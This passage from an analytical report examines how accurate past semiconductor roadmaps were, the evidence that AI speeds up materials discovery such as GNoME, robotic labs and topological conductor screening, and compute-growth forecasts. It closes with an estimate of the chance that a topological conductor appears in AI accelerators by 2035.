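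Manufacturers kept increasing performance by putting more processing cores on each chip, so the forecast was less accurate for clock speed than for overall performance. But it could have misled anyone comparing a new material with silicon. A 10-gigahertz chip made from the new material would have looked uncompetitive with the forecast 33-gigahertz processor, even though its clock speed would have been more than twice that of the desktop chips on sale.

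The error also appears in a well-known forecast about AI. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, that uses the roadmap's 2002 projections for the years up to 2016.

### What the roadmap got right

ITRS's *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) was much more accurate about density. It projected that high-performance processors would have 2.85 billion transistors per square centimetre in 2016. NVIDIA's P100, an AI accelerator from that year, has 15.3 billion transistors on 6.1 square centimetres, or 2.5 billion per square centimetre, so the forecast was only 14% too high.

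However, the industry did not reach that density in the way the roadmap expected. The roadmap projected transistor gates 9 nanometres long, but those in Intel's best process in 2016 were about 20 nanometres long. It also named extreme ultraviolet light as the most probable way to pattern the chips of 2013 and 2016. Manufacturers began using this light in volume only around 2019, and until then they patterned the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. The roadmap had mentioned a two-pass version of that method as a possible aid. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the density of future chips correctly without knowing which technology would be needed to make them.

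The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it, and its wiring section was almost entirely red by the end of the decade. The lack of known solutions made new materials worth studying, but engineers found ways to keep using copper, and most chip wiring is still made of it in 2026.

The roadmap was right about the central question of whether something would replace CMOS. The 2005 chapter stated that none of the technologies then in development had a real prospect of doing so, and predicted that most of them would complement silicon instead. In 2011 ITRS forecast that CMOS would remain the main basis for chips for another decade, and it has lasted longer than that.

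The prediction that new devices would complement silicon has only partly come true. The 2005 chapter described a growing consensus that, from about 2020, computers would combine many novel devices on a silicon platform. Manufacturers now combine many chips in one package, but nearly all the chips are silicon. The 2011 edition suggested that new devices might first enter computers as special-purpose accelerators. Special-purpose accelerators have become very important for AI, but manufacturers make them with CMOS.

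### Three technologies endorsed in 2011

Some time before the 2011 edition, the committee in charge of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) asked for one or two promising technologies that deserved faster development. The working groups held two workshops and made separate comparisons of nine memories and seven information-processing devices. They chose two memories, spin-transfer MRAM and resistive memory, and one family of logic devices, carbon electronics (nanotubes and graphene). The 2009 edition had already highlighted carbon electronics, and the 2011 edition added the two memories. In 2011, ITRS thought all three would probably be ready for manufacture within five to ten years, between 2016 and 2021.

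Spin-transfer MRAM met the deadline when Samsung began volume production of the embedded version in 2019. IRDS (2016) described it as unlikely to replace the flash used for mass storage, but reported much interest in using it instead of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. So far it has mainly replaced the flash built into small processors, a narrower role than some had hoped.

Resistive memory was ahead of schedule, at least in a small market. It stores a bit by changing the resistance of a thin insulator, often by forming and breaking a conducting path through it. Gleixner and Mouli (2013), in slides from the memory maker Micron, listed Adesto's resistive memory as a replacement for EEPROM, which holds small amounts of data when the power is off. Some microcontrollers now use resistive memory.

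Carbon electronics missed the deadline for reasons already given in the 2011 chapter. Graphene transistors could not switch off, which made them unsuitable for digital logic, and no growth process could control the position and type of nanotubes. The working groups chose carbon partly because research on it might lead to entirely new ways of processing information. That is a good reason to fund research, but not to forecast manufacture within ten years.

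ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices Summary* (2013) repeated the five-to-ten-year forecast for all three technologies, which moved the latest date from 2021 to 2023. Carbon missed that date too. Repeating the same interval in each new forecast can hide missed dates indefinitely, so forecasters should record the original date.

Two of the three endorsements were therefore hits if any commercial product counts, but none were if a hit must replace main memory or the transistors in mainstream processors. The 2011 chapter also set a goal of developing new memories to replace SRAM, and possibly flash, by 2018. Flash makers instead stacked their memory cells vertically, and IRDS reported that chips with 64 layers were entering volume production in 2016.

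The labels for the ratings had changed by 2011 too. In 2005, a total of 17 meant that a device was slightly worse than silicon, but in 2011 the same total meant slightly better. Under the 2011 labels, eight logic technologies had the potential to beat silicon, but the best logic device scored 18.9, just below the 19 that a device equal to silicon would get.

### How accurate long-range forecasts are

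Studies of other forecasts can show whether the chip roadmaps were unusually good or bad. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. This is a reason for caution about polls of specialists like the one in 2005.

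Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those about computers and communications.

That high figure probably does not apply to new computing materials. A forecast of cheaper or more capable computers can come true with any material, but a forecast of a computer made from a particular material also requires that material to be adopted. Kay (1998) notes in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who extended past trends from 1966 would have expected far more from new materials than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little.

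*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used a stricter test on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The event had to occur within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it.

| Study | Sample | Test | Success rate |
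|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions from 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled or being fulfilled | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 | Panel judged them good and timely | Less than half |
| Mullins, all subjects | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | Within the allowed dates | 35% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 of those forecasts | Within the allowed dates | 37% |

Forecasts in Mullins's sample were about as likely to be too early as too late. Her team left out more than 300 other forecasts that it could not check, often for lack of information, and including them might have changed the success rate.

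Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. But the expert forecasts all came from a single 1964 document, so the low score may reflect its authors or subjects rather than expert opinion in general. Extending a trend can also fail badly when a physical limit interrupts it, as with the forecast of a 33-gigahertz processor.

In an earlier study of 300 technology forecasts, published in 2013, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones. This fits the roadmap's record on clock speeds. Mullins found no clear difference between forecasts for ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years ahead, but her sample contained no short-range forecasts.

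Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more optimistic conclusion about 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high, but found that accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and those meant to have physical effects. Average accuracy across all technologies is therefore a poor guide to accuracy for any one kind.

A forecast's score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the subject. Under Mullins's rule, spin-transfer MRAM would be the only success among the three technologies endorsed in 2011. Resistive memory would count as a failure because it went on sale before 2016, even though an early product would hardly disappoint someone who wants the technology. Forecasters who care whether a material will arrive at all should score that separately from the date.

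### Roadmaps as plans

Roadmaps are meant to influence the future as well as describe it, so scoring them as ordinary forecasts can be unfair. A new generation of chips needs light sources, masks, coatings and inspection tools from many companies, and each can take years to develop. No supplier wants to finish long before the others. With a shared timetable, they all know when their part will be needed. ITRS (2001) credits the roadmaps published since 1992 with giving suppliers guidance and researchers clear targets.

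The density forecast may have been accurate partly because companies spent money to make it come true. The roadmap defines Moore's law as the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every 1.5 to 2 years, and acknowledges that some people regard the law as a "self-fulfilling" prophecy (reproduced in Allan, 2010).

A roadmap could also contribute to a technology's failure. ITRS wrote that its 2005 ratings could inform the industry's choice of investments. If a low rating discouraged funding, a good device might have failed for lack of money, so a device's failure alone does not show that its rating was correct.

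Coordination has limits, however. The industry shared a clock speed target but could not meet it because the chips would have overheated. The 2005 roadmap also discussed moving from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers, but manufacturers still use 300 mm wafers because switching would have required enormous spending on new equipment. Endorsing carbon electronics also did not produce nanotubes pure enough for a large processor.

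A roadmap's forecasts for silicon are more reliable than its forecasts for silicon's rivals, at least over a few years, because companies plan factories and equipment around the silicon targets. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors made no such commitment to the devices in its 2005 chapter on emerging technologies, and stated that including a device did not mean endorsing it. Ratings of emerging devices could also go years without an update. *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2018) still compared them using a review from 2013.

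## Studies of AI in materials research

All the lags and success rates so far come from materials that people developed with little or no help from AI. If AI now makes this work much faster, future lags may be shorter than past ones. Most of the evidence on this concerns predicting new materials, the earliest stage, and very little concerns getting a material into a chip factory.

### Screening for better wires

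James Rondinelli's group at Northwestern University worked with IBM to find topological materials that could replace copper in thin wires. In *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025) searched three online catalogues of topological materials and the published literature, partly by hand. They kept mainly elements and two-element compounds, because more complex crystals need too much computer memory, and excluded magnetic materials. Compounds that nobody had made also had to be stable according to the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. The final list has 100 entries, including copper and a few other conductors for comparison.

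For each entry, the team modelled a nanowire at absolute zero and calculated how easily electrons passed through it as it got narrower. The transmission follows

*T* = *T*ₛ + *gW*

where *W* is the width, *g* is the contribution of the interior per unit of width, and *T*ₛ is the contribution of the surface. Extending the line to zero width gives *T*ₛ. Six combinations of direction and surface, each at five electron energies, give 30 values per material. The study's dataset of 3,000 values therefore covers only 100 materials.

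The five compounds that stood out were titanium sulfide, zirconium diboride, and the nitrides of molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten. The team tested the effect of roughness on three of them by removing 1% and then 5% of the surface at random. It also calculated the product of resistivity and mean free path, which should be low if an ordinary metal is to be used in thin wires. The copper value in the table comes from its bulk resistivity and mean free path of 39 nm.

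| Material | Surface transmission lost as roughness rises from 1% to 5% | Resistivity × mean free path (10⁻¹⁶ Ω·m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium sulfide | 48% | 37–41 |
| Zirconium diboride | 65% | 11–12 |
| Molybdenum nitride | 75% | 2.1–2.8 |
| Niobium arsenide | 51% | Not given |
| Copper | Not given | 6.6 |

The two measures rank the new candidates in opposite orders. Titanium sulfide keeps the most surface conduction but has the worst value on the measure for ordinary metals. Molybdenum nitride has a better value than copper on that measure, but its interior would carry most of the current, so it would work largely as an ordinary metal.

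Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed the screening's results. Tyner and colleagues knew of no report that anyone had made titanium sulfide in the form they modelled. Low-resistivity zirconium diboride films date from the 1980s, but Northwestern Engineering's *New Materials Could Keep Electrons Moving in Tiny Chips* lists making and testing the three compounds above as next steps. IBM has tested cobalt silicide wires on whole wafers, according to *Resistivity scaling study of topological CoSi wires for interconnects beyond copper*, but cobalt silicide was a candidate before the screening.

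AI also played a smaller part than readers might infer from the word "accelerated". The team found its candidates with conventional quantum-mechanical simulation, which it sped up with efficient programming. It used machine learning to estimate the energy of each surface, then trained a second model on the results to predict the surface transmission of other compounds.

Better calculations can also reveal new constraints on using a material. In *Framework to identify defect-insensitive electron transport in topological semimetals*, Joyce, Kelley and colleagues (2026) modelled every possible missing atom in four materials. They found that surface conduction withstood these defects only on certain crystal faces and at certain electron energies. A manufacturer might therefore need to control the crystal orientation of every wire, which screening cannot do.

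### GNoME's predicted crystals

Google DeepMind produced a much larger set of predictions in 2023. Its system, GNoME, used neural networks to estimate the energy of possible crystals, checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, and trained the networks again on the results. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports 2.2 million predicted crystals, of which about 380,000 are theoretically stable, meaning that no combination of competing compounds has lower energy.

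The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's predicted crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 published GNoME crystals with more than 81,000 formulas in a database of known crystals. Only 3.6% of the GNoME crystals use a combination of elements that already appears in the database, but 76.8% have a familiar ratio of atoms. GNoME's novelty therefore comes mostly from putting new combinations of elements into familiar ratios. However, crystals with the same ratio can have different structures, and the 5,000 may not represent the rest of GNoME's crystals.

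*A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) is more favourable, and credits GNoME with more than 45,000 new structural types. For a forecaster, the dispute over novelty matters less than the property GNoME predicted, which was stability. A material must be stable to be used in a wire or a transistor, but stability does not indicate whether a crystal conducts well, makes good contacts or survives at 400 °C.

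Few of the crystals are known to exist. The GNoME team counted 736 that other laboratories had already made independently, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists 17 that laboratories had made recently. Neither number is a success rate, because hardly anyone has tried to make the others. Counting each prediction as a discovery would greatly lower the hit rate. Even if 38 of the 380,000 crystals became products, which would be a remarkable achievement, the hit rate would be 0.01%. Forecasters who compare hit rates before and after AI need to start counting at the same point in both periods, such as the first measured sample.

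### Robotic laboratories

Making one predicted crystal can take months of experiments. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software chose recipes based on published work, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the software proposed another. At the reported rate, one such laboratory would need about 430 years to make 380,000 compounds.

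Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of its products was new. They thought the laboratory had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known. The main problem was disorder. A calculation usually gives each metal its own fixed position in the crystal, but in a real sample two metals may share positions at random. The disordered version is often a known compound, and its X-ray pattern can look much like that of the predicted one. The A-Lab's developers defended their central result that a robotic laboratory could plan and carry out syntheses without people.

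GNoME's predictions could have the same problem. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* reports that 81% of the four-element GNoME crystals it rates as possible to make contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. More metals mean more opportunities for atoms to swap places.

Later robotic laboratories have mostly avoided the dispute over novelty by measuring performance. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system that explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. They used it to find an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. But a catalyst needs far less uniformity than a chip does.

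In work published in 2025, Argonne National Laboratory's Polybot searched for better ways to coat and treat films of PEDOT:PSS, the polymer used in many electrochemical transistors. The best recipes gave an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre, which is good for a transparent film, but bulk copper is about 130 times as conductive. Polybot improved the processing of a known material, and this kind of work takes up much of the time after a discovery.

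In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data in a widely cited 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. In the paper, an MIT doctoral student reported that scientists at a large company who used an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. Nobody should use these figures as evidence that AI's gains shrink at later stages between discovery and product, or for any other purpose.

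### AI agents and Majorana 2

Microsoft gives the most detailed account of AI agents working on a new computing device. Preparing one of its quantum devices involves setting hundreds of parameters and measuring the result, and each step took a person weeks. Zulfi Alam, who leads the quantum programme, says an earlier attempt to automate the measurements with machine learning failed. He says an AI agent has now shortened the cycle by orders of magnitude. Another agent searched fabrication data and traced a problem to an uncalibrated temperature sensor. Agents also help staff in several countries search nearly two decades of records.

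However, the account does not credit AI with the chip's main improvement, the change from aluminium to lead. It says that this research began long before AI agents existed and that the team used agents to help manage manufacturing. Other researchers published work on lead and indium arsenide nanowires in 2021. The technical paper, *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, does not mention AI.

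The size of the speed-up is also hard to judge. Microsoft doesn't say how long the work took before or after it used the agents, and it published the account on the day it put the same AI software on general sale. Its earlier tests sent current through a whole wire, which limited how many devices the team could test at once. The new method uses radio signals at each end and is better suited to testing devices in parallel, so some of the gain may come from better measurement rather than from the agents.

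Automated tuning is risky in a field where physicists still dispute whether the main effect is real, because a system that can search hundreds of settings for a desired signal can also find accidental patterns faster than a person could. Alam describes the agent as asking "where do I find the lowest point where everything sort of works?" Publishing a record of every setting the agents tried would let outsiders check for such patterns.

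### AI in chip factories

Chip companies already use AI and faster simulation widely. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* reports that a quantum-mechanical simulation that took five days on 64 processor cores takes about two hours on one NVIDIA GPU. Applied Materials uses NVIDIA's software to simulate how atomic defects affect transistors. Kumar's *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (2026) reports that Micron uses machine learning to find defect patterns on wafers.

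None of these examples shows a shorter time to integrate or qualify a new material. Many of the other reported gains concern chip design, which begins once a production process is available or nearly so. TSMC says some customers want to cut chip development from 18 months to 12, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026). Even in chip design, the reported speed-ups come from software vendors or their customers and often use different baselines, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026).

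A faster simulation saves little time if a slow physical step follows it. Suppose engineers simulate a process for five days and then wait 90 days for test wafers. Cutting the simulation to two hours shortens each round from 95 days to just over 90, or by about 5%. The engineers would save more time if better simulations let them run fewer rounds.

### Speeding up one part of a chain

The same arithmetic applies to the whole lag. If discovery takes *d* years and AI makes it *a* times as fast, and the later stages take *l* years and become *b* times as fast, then

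lag = *d*/*a* + *l*/*b*

The table uses an assumed 20-year lag, split for illustration into five years for discovery and 15 for everything after it. In real projects, these stages overlap.

| Discovery | Later stages | Total lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 20 |
| Instant | Unchanged | 15 |
| Unchanged | 1.5 times as fast | 15 |
| Unchanged | Twice as fast | 12.5 |
| 10 times as fast | Twice as fast | 8 |
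| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 2 |

Making discovery instant saves no more time than making the later stages one and a half times as fast. Faster discovery saves no time for niobium arsenide, polaritons or organic semiconductors, because physicists have already discovered them. AI could still find a better material in the same family, but that material would have to go through most of the stages of development.

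Hafnium dioxide is a useful precedent, because its volume production came 11 years after calculations had ruled out most of its rivals.

### How AI could shorten process development

The best argument against relying on past lags is that capable AI could also speed up the work that follows discovery. Suppose a new material needs 40 consecutive rounds of test wafers at three months each, or ten years in total. If simulation made three quarters of the rounds unnecessary, the work would take two and a half years, even though each remaining round still took three months. Testing several versions in parallel could also save time, as long as no version depended on the results of another. Alam describes a similar aim at Microsoft, where simulations would ideally leave only one experiment to do.

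In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers specify the properties a circuit needs, such as current and leakage, and that software work backwards to a suitable shape and material for the device. Full simulations are too slow for such a search, so machine-learning models trained on them would do most of it, and full simulations would check the best designs. The team cites good agreement with measurements on thin layers of phosphorus in silicon, and says its method correctly predicted the result of one experiment in advance.

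Researchers can also use simulation to look for manufacturing problems early. Tyner and colleagues calculated that atoms should move less easily through titanium sulfide, zirconium diboride and molybdenum nitride than through copper, which would help wires last longer. They also found that titanium sulfide and zirconium diboride should not react with silicon dioxide. A developer could use such results to reject a bad candidate before it reaches a pilot line.

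These methods work best when people already understand the physics. Silicon and phosphorus are among the most studied materials in electronics, whereas a new material may fail for a reason that nobody has put into the simulation, such as residue from a transfer step. In lifetime tests, AI could recognise the causes of failure from fewer samples, but engineers must still age some real devices to find out what those causes are. Parallel trials also need more production tools and wafers, and Morgan's experts already put the cost of a commercial demonstration at close to $1 billion.

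AI would also speed up work on silicon. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite, GPUs become about 47 times as efficient in 15 years. If AI halved a rival material's 15-year development time but also doubled the pace of silicon's progress, the rival would arrive after seven and a half years and still compete with GPUs about 47 times as efficient as when its development began, so its chance of winning would be no better. A replacement for copper in the thinnest wires would be less affected, because copper's resistance rises at that size for physical reasons that faster engineering cannot remove.

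## Forecasts of the hardware AI will run on

Forecasts of AI progress usually depend on how much computing power developers will have, which depends on how fast AI chips improve and how much people spend on them. These forecasts rarely mention materials, so anyone who wants to know whether a new material would change them has to work out which part of the calculation it would affect.

### Better chips and more money

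According to the *Trends in AI* dashboard, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

Computing power sold is performance per dollar multiplied by dollars spent. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so spending must have grown by about 70% a year. The two trends cover different periods, however, so the yearly totals in the table are a better guide. They are sums of the quarterly spending that Epoch AI lists for 24 types of chip, in constant 2025 dollars.

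| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $39bn to $120bn (3.1×) | $120bn to $196bn (1.6×) | 5.0× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× | 2.35× |
| Computing power bought | 3.8× | 3.1× | 11.8× |
| Share of growth due to better chips | 15% | 57% | 35% |

The last row compares logarithms, because the two factors multiply. Over the two years, about a third of the growth came from better chips and the rest from more spending. The split changed sharply because chips improve in jumps. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The estimate of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

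These figures use each chip's theoretical peak performance, and other measures give different growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.7-fold in 2025, less than the 3.1-fold growth in the table.

Prices also include profit, so stronger competition could make computing much cheaper without any technical advance. Epoch AI estimates that the components of four designers' chips cost about $53 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of what buyers spent on AI chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because the comparison uses the price Google pays its suppliers, which doesn't include a profit margin like NVIDIA's.

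### What made the chips better

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names three main sources of improvement: better chip architecture, denser transistors and number formats with fewer bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do each second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further reductions.

Shorter numbers contribute little to the 49% a year, though, because that measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. If the gains from shorter numbers ended, AI would therefore slow more than the measured trend would.

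Architecture matters because AI needs only a few kinds of arithmetic. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had grown by about 20% a year, and treats tensor cores (circuits built to multiply arrays of numbers) as a separate source of gains. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which includes tensor cores and covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, reports that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by about 62% a year.

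In the same study, the size and bandwidth of the memory beside the processor improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. If both trends continued for ten years, arithmetic would become about 130 times as fast, while memory bandwidth would grow eightfold. A material that improved memory or the links to it would therefore help AI more than a faster switch would.

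Chipmakers deal with this problem today by using stacked memory and advanced packaging, which lets a designer add silicon without waiting for smaller transistors. The stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

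None of these improvements depended on replacing the silicon channel, or copper as the main wiring metal.

### Cotra's price assumption

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, an influential forecast of when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She combined an estimate of the computation required with forecasts of its price, spending and algorithmic progress. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, then level off by 2100 after increasing a millionfold.

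She described how prices could improve about 144-fold over the first 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Spreading development costs over longer product lives, lower prices as progress slowed, and larger-scale production would each contribute a factor of two. Transistors provide only 22% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale, and silicon could supply that share.

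A 144-fold gain is 2.2 orders of magnitude, so nearly four of the six assumed would come after about 2040. By then silicon may be close to its limits, and gains that large would require either much cheaper manufacturing or devices that nobody has yet developed.

Cotra thought the price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model, but it has held up well so far. Epoch AI's chip overview also puts the long-run doubling time of performance per dollar at about 2.5 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds she was close on both price and spending. Her main error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had forecast.

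The computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra expected. Cheaper computing, at 1.49-fold a year, would account for only about a sixth of that growth. Cotra's hardware forecast was roughly right, but many forecasters now think her central date, in the 2050s, is decades too late.

### Two orders of magnitude or six

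Later forecasts cover how far chips could improve if AI did the research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that energy efficiency could rise by about two orders of magnitude within the current approach, and by about six if chips came close to Landauer's limit. They call their work a rough research note.

Ho and colleagues estimated a 200-fold improvement for CMOS. Davidson and colleagues compare current chips with Landauer's limit. They assume that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, in which case the limit would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put current chips at about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

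Working devices would fall short of that limit. If erasing each bit took 60 *k*T, the energy barrier in Nikonov and Young's benchmark, about 4.5 orders of magnitude of improvement would remain, or about 160 times more than the CMOS estimate. Reversible circuits or computing inside memory might provide some of that extra gain with familiar materials, but much of it would probably need a new kind of device.

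*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses these limits to study a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. It estimates that factories would take months to adopt a new technology and many more months to produce a useful stock of chips. It gives a 65% chance that this loop would be strong enough to accelerate progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

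### A new design and a new material

A new chip design can realistically take many months to be widely adopted. NVIDIA's GB300 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the second quarter of 2025, and it accounted for 53% of spending by the fourth quarter. Number formats spread more slowly, because new chips have to support them and developers have to learn to train with them. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* reports that two 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of model training. The table compares these lags with those of materials that came to be used in computers.

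| Change | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 chip | First recorded sales, 2025 | More than half of spending on AI chips | About half a year |
| 16-bit number formats | Introduction | Half of model training | About 3 years |
| Spin valve | Working structure, 1990 | First disk drive, 1997 | 7 years |
| Hafnium dioxide | Stability calculation, 1996 | Processors in volume, 2007 | 11 years |
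| Embedded MRAM | Spin-transfer theory, 1996 | Volume production, 2019 | 23 years |

The GB300 figure excludes chip design time. Adding the 18-month development period that some of TSMC's customers want to shorten brings it to about two years, which is still much shorter than the lag for any of the materials.

Forethought notes in an appendix that factories can often start making a new chip design without delay, whereas a new lithography machine has to be built and installed. Basic materials science can have "very long time lags". Forethought leaves these lags out of its main estimate because it considers materials science a smaller driver of progress than chip design or lithography. It also expects the faster parts of the work to improve AI, which will then shorten the longer lags.

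The first argument is reasonable for the next two orders of magnitude of improvement, which silicon could provide, but less convincing beyond that. A forecaster who combines the six-order limit with a lag of many months assumes that new devices can enter factories about as quickly as new designs do. AI might eventually make that true, but there is still little evidence that it speeds up the integration of new materials.

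### A topological conductor by 2035

A specific question makes these assumptions easier to examine. Will a mass-produced AI accelerator contain a topological conductor by 2035?

A loosely defined question could produce a "yes" without any new technology, because chipmakers already line copper wires with tantalum nitride, and Tyner and colleagues picked out a crystalline form of the same compound in their screening. A "yes" here therefore requires that the topological material be the main conductor in some of the chip's signal wires and that the manufacturer sell at least 100,000 of the chips.

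Let *h* be the probability that the material ever reaches such a product, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of successful materials that do so within *t* years. Year 0 is 2015, when physicists confirmed that niobium arsenide and related crystals were topological semimetals, so 2026 is year 11 and 2035 is year 20.

Before taking account of what has happened since 2015, the probability of a first product between 2026 and 2035 is *h*(*F*(20) − *F*(11)). But no product has appeared by 2026, which had a probability of 1 − *hF*(11). Dividing the first by the second gives

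*P* = *h*(*F*(20) − *F*(11)) / (1 − *hF*(11))

Suppose the lags follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lags form a bell curve. With a median of 20 years and a spread of 0.5, about two thirds of lags fall between 12 and 33 years. Then *F*(11) is 0.116 and *F*(20) is 0.5. If *h* is 0.1,

*P* = 0.1 × 0.384 / 0.988 ≈ 3.9%.

The inputs are illustrative, so the table shows what happens when they change.

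| Median lag | *h* = 0.02 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.7% | 3.6% | 12.4% |
| 20 years | 0.8% | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| 30 years | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.6% |

The hit rate, *h*, affects the probability far more than the lag does. Raising *h* from 0.02 to 0.3 multiplies the probability by about 15, while halving the median lag from 20 years to 10 hardly changes it. With a 10-year median, 58% of successful materials would already have reached a product by year 11, so fewer successes would remain. Those would come sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel.

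The starting date can matter more. If counting begins in 2024, with the first measurements on thin niobium phosphide films, 2035 is only year 11. With *h* at 0.1, the probability is about 1% for a 20-year median and 6% for a 10-year median. The lag has a large effect here because little time has passed in which a product could have failed to appear.

No data set gives the right value of *h*. A value of 0.3 is about the success rate that managers reported to McKinsey for chemical projects that companies had already chosen to fund, so it is generous for a material still in the laboratory. Topological conductors have two advantages over a typical discovery, because copper conducts less well in thin wires and sputtering already works for niobium phosphide. But they have to beat ruthenium and molybdenum, which are years ahead in development, and their use in a sensor or a phone chip would not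 count as a hit. As a judgement, a forecast of between 1% and 5% seems reasonable.

IBM took seven years to turn the spin valve into a product. At that pace, a chipmaker aiming to sell chips with topological connections by 2035 would need a working connection, including its junctions with other wires, by about 2028. Nobody has yet demonstrated one, so 2035 is possible but would require unusually fast progress.

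By the same formula, if AI doubled the speed of development from 2026 onwards, the nine years to 2035 would bring 18 years of progress at the current speed, and the central estimate would rise from 3.9% to 6.6%. Even if development became instant, the estimate would reach only 8.9%, because most materials would still fail. To raise it further, AI would also have to raise *h*, for example by finding ways around defects that now rule a material out. But AI could also lower *h* by improving copper, ruthenium and silicon.

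The chance that a particular material will succeed is much lower than the chance that at least one new material will. If ten independent candidates each had a 3.9% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 33%. Real candidates are not independent, because several compete for the same place in a chip and one's success can eliminate the others. Even so, a forecaster can doubt that niobium phosphide will succeed and still consistently expect some new material in the accelerators of 2035.

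### The case that new materials will hardly matter

Even a successful conductor might have little effect on AI by 2035. If it cut an accelerator's energy use by 20%, which is optimistic for a material that only suits the thinnest wires, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do 25% more computing. At the current rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world's quarterly purchases of computing power grow by 25% in about three months.

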